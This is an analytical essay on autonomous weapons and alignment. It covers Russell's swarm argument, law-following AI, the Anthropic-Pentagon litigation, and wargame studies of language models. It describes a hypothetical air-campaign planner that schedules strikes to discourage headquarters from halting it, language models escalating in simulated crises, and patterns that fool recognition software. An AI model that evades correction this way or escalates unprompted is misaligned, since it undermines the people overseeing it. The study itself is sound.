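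Automation bias is another argument for treating supervision as a single problem. A programmer who accepts an AI's code without reading it and a soldier who accepts a target after a glance are making the same mistake, and both are likely to make it more often as the software improves. Both may also get little feedback, because a bug can stay hidden for years and a bombing can destroy the evidence of whether the person killed was a fighter.

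The argument that the likeness is superficial is that the two problems have different remedies. An army can restore supervision by flying fewer drones, hiring 15 operators instead of one, improving its reports or bombing more slowly. These measures are expensive or unwelcome, but armies know how to take them, and an operator who can see the target properly will often judge it better than the drone does. If no human can evaluate an AI's answer, hiring a hundred more people doesn't help.

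That argument is convincing for drones that propose vehicles as targets one at a time, but less so for a program that scores people by patterns in their phone records and contacts. Analysts may not be able to follow how the program reached a score, but they can still check the result by looking for independent evidence that the person is a fighter. They lose that check if they treat the score as the only evidence, as some soldiers in Gaza reportedly did. They would also lose it if software proposed a month of strikes on the grounds that together they would make the enemy give up. An officer could study that proposal for as long as he liked without learning whether it was right. He would have some of the same trouble with a plan from his own staff, but he could question the people who wrote it.

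## Whose intent the weapon should serve

Better supervision doesn't help when the supervisor is the danger. An operator who orders his drones to kill everyone in a village may have plenty of time to decide, a clear view of the situation and a weapon that does exactly what he orders. Stuart Russell, a leading author on alignment, thinks the gravest threat from autonomous weapons is this kind of use, in which the weapons work properly.

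### Russell's argument

Russell joined the debate in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against "killer robots". Its letter warned that a robot might attack children playing with toy guns. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), Russell writes that he has come to see the focus on accidental targeting as a "strategic mistake".

American and British diplomats say autonomous weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Russell objects that this assumes armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If other people use them more often, for other purposes and against other targets, far more civilians could die, even if every shot hits the intended person. Campaigners who argue from the risk of accidents also have a weaker case each time the software improves.

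He compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. The programmers don't choose its moves, but nobody suspects it of malice. He rejects the comparison to Skynet, the software in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity.

Stuart Russell's main worry is that autonomous weapons, by definition, don't need a person to supervise each attack, so the number of attacks depends only on the number of weapons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he says he has heard that a large military drone can need up to 15 people to launch, steer and maintain it. At that rate, 100,000 drones would need 1.5 million people, whereas one person could launch 100,000 small autonomous ones.

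Russell thinks a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. He told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, which would put a full container at £6 million. He expects such weapons to spread as rifles have, with about 100 million AK-47s now outside government hands. A large enough swarm could kill as many people as a hydrogen bomb without leaving a radioactive wasteland. Its users could also target a particular group, such as all males aged 12 to 60 in a city or all members of a religious group. A conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without passing any obvious threshold.

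Russell's figure of a million drones in a container is a projection. According to a version of the argument published by the World Economic Forum (2022), full autonomy then required quadcopters about 50 centimetres across, though special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would have 67 cubic centimetres each, roughly a cube four centimetres wide. If the drones were 50 centimetres across and 15 high, fewer than 2,000 would fit. Russell's figure therefore depends on much smaller chips, and on batteries that can power such small drones until they reach their victims.

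He accuses governments that want these weapons of a "sole ownership fallacy", the assumption that only they and their allies will have them. He reminds them that American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become a cheap means of mass extermination, and that President Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969.

His remedies would restrict what factories can make. Inspectors would look for mass production, and drones built for human pilots would have a physical gap between the computer and the firing circuit, so that nobody could make them autonomous by changing the software. If the major powers refuse a full ban, he would reluctantly accept one that covers only small weapons. These measures limit who can get a swarm but wouldn't make a weapon better at doing what its owner wants.

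### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus responded to Russell's BBC lecture in the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*. He thinks one could make a case for banning small anti-personnel weapons, but finds it unclear that they are comparable to weapons of mass destruction or landmines. He sees no evident reason why autonomous weapons pose a special problem, since people can use any weapon to kill illegally and indiscriminately. He adds that soldiers, like civilians, need protection, and that AI may help provide it.

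Russell has a good answer on the special problem, which is that nobody can aim thousands of rifles at once. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, the analyst Paul Scharre points out that nets, bullets, microwaves, jamming and other drones can all stop small drones, and that people will invest more in such defences as the threat grows. (Jamming would achieve less against drones that need no radio link.)

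Zachary Kallenborn has argued for classing drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, but he expects only states to have the most advanced ones. On the podcast he gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. The cult had roughly a billion dollars, but a member who fell into a vat of what it believed was botulinum toxin climbed out unharmed. Russell replies that companies already sell autonomous drones, while none sells biological weapons.

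One of those drones is the Turkish Kargu, which forces in Libya used in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters, according to a 2021 United Nations report. Russell presents this as a deliberate violation of the law rather than an accident. The example is doubtful because fighters who retreat without surrendering are generally lawful targets. Turkey's ambassador in Geneva also denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, though it had been advertised as autonomous and Russell had kept a copy of the advertisements.

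The claim about mass destruction is a forecast about manufacturing, and it may be wrong. Obedient weapons would be dangerous even if it is, since a few hundred drones could destroy a village.

Other campaigners still use the argument. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tegmark statement on DoW ultimatum* (2026), its president, Max Tegmark, warned of cheap "weapons of assassination and mass destruction" in the hands of non-state groups. The Standard's *AI risks* reports that in February 2025 Russell called Google's retreat from its promise not to work on AI weapons "unfortunate" and said AI systems must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm. In September 2026 he was talking mainly about superintelligence. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* quotes him as wanting a barrier that no AI system may pass until its makers demonstrate that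 it is safe. That fear is about a system nobody could direct, whereas the concern about swarms is that somebody could direct them to do harm.

### What intent alignment leaves untouched

If Russell is right, a complete solution to intent alignment would not prevent the atrocities he fears, because the weapons' users intend them. It might even encourage such attacks, since the users would no longer worry that the swarm might miss its victims or turn on its users.

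Alignment researchers don't deny this. Shah and colleagues classify such cases as misuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines Kim Jong-un using perfect alignment techniques to build AI that faithfully helps him crush dissidents. A swarm that commits genocide at its user's request is aligned in the strict sense, which considers only the user's intent.

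The obvious reply is to align the weapon with something other than its user, such as the law or the interests of humanity, both of which fit Gabriel's list of targets. The genocidal swarm is badly misaligned by either standard, so the danger becomes an alignment problem again. But this doesn't settle who could make the weapon's builders adopt that standard. A group that builds its own swarm to murder its neighbours won't program it to respect the Genocide Convention. Alignment with the law can restrain only people who depend on others for their weapons, such as an officer whose army bought them or a president whose parliament set the requirements.

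### AI that puts the law above its user

O'Keefe and colleagues have the second sort of case in mind. They call an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows that person's instructions. A loyal agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal is an "AI henchman". Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, it obeys any law when breaking it would hurt its principal. A law-following AI is also loyal, but only within the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* adds that it must refuse illegal orders and must not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

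They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2032. An American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her rival. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, steer it off the bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. The agents carry out the order because they are henchmen, whereas human soldiers would have a duty to disobey it.

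The proposal has a basis in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes agents have their own obligation to obey the law, partly so that those they act for can't profit from harm the agents do to third parties. An AI agent has no such obligation unless lawmakers create one.

O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this practical, because designers no longer have to translate each statute into code. In the tests they cite, GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Newer models are much more capable. But a weapon also has to get the facts right, and a drone programmed with the Geneva Conventions may still mistake a spade for a rifle. The proposal is more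 promising for an order like the president's, where the facts are clear. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* cites experts who think the conventions could be encoded in weapons, but reports that such proposals are not under consideration.

Some prefer the law to moral values because laws come from public institutions, while companies would choose the values. In 2024, for example, Google's attempt to make Gemini produce diverse pictures led it to draw German soldiers of 1943 as members of several races, and critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics.

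Obeying the law is still a low standard for a weapon. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shereshevsky and Shany (2025) object even to autonomous weapons that follow the rules of war better than people do. Those rules permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but don't oblige them to. A soldier who finds an enemy conscript asleep beside a road may kill him or leave him alone. A drone built to attack every lawful target would kill him. Designers could program it to spare sleeping soldiers, but mercy that depends on the circumstances is no easier to specify than proportionality.

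### A weapon that judges its commander

A weapon that refuses unlawful orders has to decide which orders are unlawful, and it will sometimes be wrong. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a future military robot should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, that otherwise breach the law of war or the rules of engagement, or that merely seem immoral. Each wider ground for refusal would stop more wrongful attacks, but also more legitimate ones.

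Suppose a commander gives 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful. A weapon that recognises 95 per cent of unlawful orders and mistakenly refuses 2 per cent of lawful ones would refuse nine or ten unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones. About 95 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, and some soldiers who needed its help would die as a result. A weapon that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders might catch just half the unlawful ones but wrongly refuse only one lawful order in 10,000. It would then make about five correct refusals and one mistake. This is a strong reason to limit refusal to manifestly unlawful orders, although the weapon would still carry out the other five unlawful ones.

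Armies would want to be able to overrule a weapon's mistaken refusal. If the commander can overrule the weapon, its refusal is no protection against the commander, but if nobody can, people have lost the power to correct the machine. An army could give the decision to a lawyer or an officer outside the chain of command. But a drone that has lost its link can't receive their decision, and soldiers under fire may not be able to wait for one.

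Refusing an order is different from resisting correction. A drone can refuse to bomb a hospital and still let technicians switch it off or rewrite its software. Accepting correction makes the drone safer if its judgment is bad, but a commander who wants to bomb the hospital could order the technicians to remove the refusal. The refusal would then protect people only if the technicians disobeyed.

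### Fewer people to persuade

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this dependence on imperfectly loyal people a significant safeguard against tyranny, and warn that replacing them with AI henchmen would weaken it. AI henchmen would not fear prison and would have no reason to testify against the leader in return for a lighter sentence.

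A simple model shows why numbers matter. If a plot needs $n$ people, and each independently has a probability $q$ of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent, a plot that needs 1,000 people has a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of staying secret. If drones and software do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 per cent. The model exaggerates how much protection comes from needing many people, because plotters choose people they trust, soldiers tend to follow their comrades, and a coup can succeed even after someone exposes it. But none of this seems likely to make a plot of 20 people riskier for the plotters than one of 1,000.

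Drones that refused to fire on parliament would restore part of the safeguard. But plotters often claim to have the law on their side. If a president declares an emergency and government lawyers approve it, a law-following drone has to decide whether to accept their claim. Soldiers have the same problem, but 1,000 soldiers will reach different conclusions. Copies of one program will probably all reach the same one, so a single persuasive legal memorandum might lead the whole force to comply.

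Governments could avoid the problem by not using AI agents in such roles. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but are sceptical, because citizens would lose the benefits of more efficient government, officials may need AI to oversee other AI, and foreign rivals might use such agents anyway. For weapons, Russell suggests that inspectors check whether an army has enough piloting stations for its piloted drones. This would also help against coups, because if every armed drone needs a pilot, a plotter still has to win over the pilots.

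### One strike and its principals

Three fighters are firing a mortar from a schoolyard at night. Their shells are landing near a platoon that has an armed drone overhead. The school's caretaker is asleep inside the building with his wife and two children.

| Principal | What the drone should do |
|---|---|
| The operator, who is with the platoon | Kill the mortar crew before the next shell lands |
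| The operator's commander | Follow the crew for an hour to find their ammunition store |
| The state | Leave the school alone, because ceasefire talks begin tomorrow |
| The law of war | Strike only if the expected harm to the family isn't excessive, and take feasible steps to spare them |
| Humanity | End the shelling with as few deaths as possible, including among the crew |

The chain of command resolves the disagreement among the operator, the commander and the state, provided that someone has given the drone information about the ceasefire talks. Civilian AI often has no such ranking. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses a shopping agent meant to help a customer but instructed by the company running it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The paper recommends that an agent be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law. Makers may also set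 conditions. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to license its models for fully autonomous weapons. Armies have a clearer order of authority than shopping sites, but it gives the final decision to the person at the top, who can do the most damage with that authority.

A weapon can be subject to both the law and a chain of command because the law mostly rules actions out. If striking the mortar would be lawful, so would tracking its crew or doing nothing, and the commander can choose among them.

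Humanity's interests are much harder to combine with a commander's. In ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, Russell proposes AI that is never completely certain of its objective and that, where it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of all humanity, not just its user. A weapon that followed this rule would give the mortar crew's lives the same weight as the platoon's. It might refuse most orders to kill, or conclude that the other side deserved to win. No army is likely to buy such a weapon, although the rule is attractive for a household assistant.

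Nobody's list of principals includes the mortar crew. Writers on alignment usually discuss outsiders as people a system might harm by accident, such as the smoker's children in Gabriel's example. The drone, however, is meant to harm the crew, and the law still gives them claims against it. If one of them walks out with his hands up, the drone must not attack him, whatever the operator wants.

The crew also have good reason to deceive the drone. Russell told the Lords committee that an army with a copy of a weapon's recognition software could print patterns on its tanks that make the software classify them as ostriches, or patterns on lampposts that make it classify them as tanks. Designers will therefore want a drone that is hard for the enemy to influence. But someone who surrenders is also trying to influence the drone, so making it harder to fool may also make it harder to surrender to.

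## Whether the difference between narrow and general systems decides the matter

Critics can object that keeping control of lethal autonomous weapons is not an alignment problem because these weapons are narrow systems. A drone watching a schoolyard can recognise a mortar, but it can't negotiate a ceasefire or find out that somebody plans to scrap it. A targeting system recognises an object and flies at it, whereas alignment researchers worry about general systems, which plan far ahead, model their supervisors and may one day outthink them. If that difference is decisive, Enemark was right to leave general AI out of the debate on weapons.

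### Four properties in one word

The word "general" covers four properties that don't have to come together:

- Range means that the system can do many kinds of task.
- Planning means that it compares long sequences of actions before taking the first.
- Knowledge of its situation means that it has information about itself, such as who supervises it and what could stop it.
- Superior capability means that its overseers can't tell whether its choices are good, however long they study them.

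| System | Range | Planning | Knowledge of its situation | Superior capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | No | No | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some tasks |

A chess program plans many moves ahead and often plays moves that its own programmers can't judge. But nothing in it represents the programmers or the power supply, so nobody worries that it will stop them from switching it off.

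The CoinRun agent had none of the four properties and still learned the wrong goal. A weapon could therefore have an alignment problem in the strict sense without any of them. The problem would be modest, because engineers who noticed it could retrain the weapon without meeting resistance.

A system can resist human control without general ability, though it needs to plan and to know something about its situation. For example, a program that only plans air campaigns might be trained in millions of simulated wars to destroy the enemy's air defences in as few days as possible. In the simulation, headquarters sometimes halts a campaign for political reasons, and the program loses points. It might learn to schedule strikes so that a halt halfway through would leave friendly pilots exposed, because headquarters rarely orders a halt in that situation. Officers reading the plan would see that the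 schedule was aggressive but might not see why. This program would be as narrow as a chess program, but controlling it would raise most of the problems that alignment researchers fear.

The range of tasks a system handles matters mainly because a wider range means many more situations to test. If 3,000 trials without a failure are enough for one kind of task, a system that handles 200 unrelated kinds needs 600,000. But a system with broad training has learned from far more situations, and may respond better to a surrender that its designers did not plan for.

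*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) also separates the range of tasks a system can do from its autonomy. It sorts AI into narrow, general and superintelligent systems, and uses a different scale for autonomy. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that people set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. The paper claims that autonomous weapons at level 2 would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversaw them responsibly. Such weapons could certainly kill a great many people, but that depends on how many there are and who launches them, which the autonomy scale doesn't measure.

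So the objection holds for the weapons known to be in use, but because they have little or no ability to plan or to model their operators, not because they are narrow. An army could make a weapon much harder to control without changing its task, by giving it a planner and a model of its chain of command.

### Whether lawful fighting needs general intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which calls autonomous weapons an early test for value alignment, suspects that an autonomous weapon may need AGI to fight lawfully. If so, any such weapon that could comply with the law would be a general system, with whatever alignment problems general systems have.

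Human Rights Watch (2016) gives a good reason to take this seriously. It argues that better sensors won't be enough to distinguish a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, because that also requires gauging what people intend. A man running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it, fleeing shellfire behind him, or trying to reach his daughter on the other side. Nobody can list in advance all the facts that might explain why he is running.

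But the law seldom requires an attack, so a weapon can avoid many violations by holding fire whenever it is unclear whether an attack would be lawful. Suppose 15 of the 100 fighters in a town are shooting from open ground with nobody else nearby. A fairly simple weapon could attack those 15 and leave the other 85 alone. Only an army that also wants to attack the 85 needs a machine that can infer people's intentions. The Institute's suggestion is therefore much more plausible for weapons that have to be both lawful and about as effective as soldiers than for weapons that only have to be lawful.

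A weapon may not need general intelligence to distinguish lawful targets from civilians. Many researchers once thought that good machine translation would require general intelligence, but programs that could only translate became good enough for most everyday purposes. Soldiers have general intelligence and still misread people at checkpoints. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, which doesn't include knowing a person's intentions with certainty.

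General ability may not be enough for lawful fighting either. Language models can explain the rules on surrender at length, but in early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

### General models beside the weapons

Armies already use general models to help people analyse intelligence and plan operations, although no generally intelligent weapon exists yet. The evidence for this use varies in strength.

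The best evidence comes from litigation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had access to "Claude Gov", a set of versions for national security work. Its terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. An appeals court order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), adds that the department used Claude "in connection with various military operations", but does not name them.

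Press reports describe some military uses of general-purpose models. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). "Support" could range from summarising intercepted messages to proposing targets, and of these two uses only proposing targets would bring the model close to a weapon's decisions.

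Language models that direct drone swarms are at an earlier stage of development. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize competition for software that would let a commander direct a swarm by voice. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's part in one entry was limited to turning spoken orders into digital instructions and did not include controlling the drones or choosing targets. This work doesn't show that a language model has directed armed drones in combat.

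Translating orders is a smaller role than targeting, but it still matters. Suppose a commander tells such a system to stop vehicles from reaching a bridge. The model turns this into a search area, a time limit and a list of vehicle types for 40 drones, and the list includes buses. Every drone is as narrow as before, and engineers would find nothing wrong with any of the classifiers. The model misread the word "vehicles", so the army has a general system's problem even though none of its drones carries a general system. A person who checks the list before launch can easily catch this error, but would have more trouble finding mistakes in a plan that assigned 40 drones different targets over six hours.

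### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed how far general models should go in this direction. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the department "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, drawing on emails and sworn statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits reflected how the models behave and fail and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 he met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable.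 Hegseth added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". That label, which the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth had also threatened to use a law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which implies he considered Claude essential.

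The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and much of it rested on the idea that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after delivery. The government's lawyers later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their only remaining argument was that the government couldn't trust a company so hostile in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

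The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The company's good intentions were irrelevant because the statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

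Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to it, because the court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).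 The second designation was still in force on 20 November.

### Reliability, values or the right to decide

Anthropic's case on weapons was mainly about reliability. If that is the whole objection, the limit should end once the models are reliable enough, and Amodei accepted in his statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. His case on surveillance was only partly about reliability. He worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but also that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more reliable model would make that second problem worse.

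The Pentagon's spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by the radio station WFMD, said in February that the department had no wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". It didn't argue in public that Claude was ready for use in such weapons. The department seems to have been refusing to rule out something it didn't want to do. That suggests the quarrel was about who had the right to decide, and Hegseth's remark about a veto supports this reading.

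The two sides may also have disagreed about substance. Parnell's phrase "human involvement" is as loose as the targeting doctrine's account of a human in the loop, and it allows weapons that count as autonomous under the Pentagon's own directive. In November, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained to CNBC that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development, prohibitions that go well beyond the two limits in the court record. Perhaps he was describing the company's ordinary terms, but his remark makes it harder to believe that the dispute was only about a principle.

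The model's own trained dispositions came up mostly in court. Lin treated the limits on the Pentagon's use as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and couldn't see how the department used it, so it might never have discovered a secret breach. The appeals court instead stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and it cited occasions when the model had refused government requests. On one of these occasions, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

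Both descriptions can be true. A contract clause doesn't change what a model does, but training does, and the customer can't easily inspect the result. General and narrow systems differ in this respect. The maker of a Harpy decides which radar signals it responds to, and a buyer can test for that. Training a language model shapes how it responds to requests of all kinds, including ones that neither the maker nor the buyer has thought of. An army that buys one therefore gets a system that its maker has already aligned to standards the army may not share.

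Katsas's reasoning applies to every developer, since any of them could in theory use training or updates to make a model refuse military work. The Pentagon can answer that only Anthropic had announced limits it would insist on. But then a company that states its limits openly is worse off than one that keeps quiet about them, which is close to Henderson's point. The Pentagon's underlying worry is still reasonable. A commander whose planning software declines a lawful request in the middle of a battle has lost some control of his own forces, however good the developer's reasons were.

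### Language models in simulated crises

A general model has some tendencies that nobody chose. It has learned from an enormous amount of writing about war, and researchers have studied how such models behave when put in charge of a simulated country.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In each run, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored how far the countries escalated, giving 60 points for a nuclear attack and 28 for other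 violence.

All five models escalated, even from the calm start, and sometimes did so abruptly. The countries tended to build up their arms. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. This is some evidence that alignment training makes a difference in this setting, but not that the trained models are safe, because ten runs without a nuclear attack are compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

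That experiment had no human players, so its scores can't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts who played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on how to respond but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the researchers had a model simulate the discussion among the players, describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A general who used such a simulation to predict his opponents' arguments would learn little about those particular people.

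Newer models have not been obviously more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games, and no model chose to surrender. With 21 games and one designer, the result may depend heavily on how Payne set up the crisis.

All three experiments have a more basic problem. A model playing a president in a nuclear crisis may be writing what presidents do in novels and strategy textbooks, where crises seldom end in compromise. An officer who launches missiles in a wargame isn't necessarily a danger in his real job. The models might also behave differently if they had information that real cities were at stake, and no experiment can safely test that.

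It's therefore unclear whether these models were misaligned in the strict sense. They had instructions to lead a country, and perhaps they led it badly. The distinction may matter less to an army, which would use the models in much the same way, by describing a crisis and asking for options. If the first three options are always strikes, tired staff officers may choose one of them, even though nobody has given the model control of a weapon.

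### Whether safety research has the wrong targets

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that discussion of how people could misuse general models has concentrated on hypothetical cases, especially whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Meanwhile, armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes kill civilians now. Commercial models have also absorbed personal data that could help someone find and target people, and no reliable method exists to prevent that use. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems, and personal data, separate from commercial models. This would in effect restore the division between narrow and general systems that armies have been removing.

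The Anthropic dispute gives this criticism some support. The company went to court rather than permit lethal autonomous warfare, but its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, which produces target lists. According to the officers who described Lavender, much of the harm in Gaza came from compiling those lists rather than from weapons that chose their own targets.

Alignment researchers can fairly reply that much of their work has nothing to do with biological weapons. Research on models that evade restrictions or confidently give wrong answers applies as much to a model used for military targeting as to one used in a bank. Training a model only on military data wouldn't make this research unnecessary, because the model could still learn the wrong goal. Someone who thinks AI might help to start a pandemic can also reasonably study that risk first, because a pandemic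 could kill far more people than strikes on any target list.

The reply is weaker on measurement. General safety tests don't measure how often a model puts the wrong person on a list, or how often an analyst notices. Measuring this would require access to real lists and to what investigators later learned about the people on them. Armies keep both secret, so even a developer that wanted to check might not be able to. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for the requests it received, but Anthropic had no access to them.

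## Whether rules for weapons prepare the way for rules on general AI

The Future of Life Institute argues that regulating autonomous weapons would be a dry run for regulating AGI. This argument depends only on weapons and AGI posing the same political problem for governments, which they could do even if they fail in completely different ways.

### The case for a dry run

The Institute expected many of the same states to matter for both autonomous weapons and AGI, and to behave similarly in both cases, keeping their best systems secret and hurrying for fear that a rival was ahead. AI researchers disagree about the dangers of AGI but had largely agreed about weapons, and thousands of them signed the Institute's 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The weapons were also unpopular and had few organised supporters, so the Institute saw them as "the easiest possible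 opportunity" for military powers to practise coordination.

A small example shows why states race. Two rivals each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each rates the outcome at 3 if neither builds it, 2 if both do, 4 if it alone has the weapon and 0 if only the rival has it. Building is better for each state whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 2 instead of 3. Suppose they sign a treaty, and $d$ is the chance that a state notices its rival cheating soon enough to build the weapon too. Cheating is then worth

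$$4(1-d) + 2d = 4 - 2d,$$

which is less than the 3 for keeping the treaty only if $d$ is above 50 per cent. If having the weapon alone is worth 10 instead of 4, $d$ has to be above 87.5 per cent.

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit and opposed campaigning for a ban, reached a similar conclusion from research on arms control. Arms control seemed to him to work only when the weapons weren't vital to national security.

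Autonomous weapons may be harder to regulate than AGI because cheating is harder to notice. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software. Training a leading general model takes a very large data centre, which inspectors could find, although a state could more easily hide what it did with the finished model. States might therefore fail to regulate autonomous weapons even if they could have regulated AGI.

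### What engineers and diplomats would learn

Bogosian also thinks a ban would waste a chance to learn. He argues that military equipment is generally more robust than civilian equipment, and that ethics panels and international watchdogs pay close attention to it. He thinks nothing will have to meet stricter standards than a machine built to kill, so AI developers should help armies test such machines and then apply the standards elsewhere. He made the same point about a complete ban in his reply to the Institute, adding that the aim for AGI should be safe development, not prohibition. He disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the Army Research Office, and said this hadn't affected his views.

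The Institute's essayist answered that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so armies could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. Bogosian wants engineers to learn how to make dangerous AI safe, whereas the Institute wants governments to learn how to decide together what machines may do. A ban would give governments more practice at this, but it would also reduce the practice engineers get.

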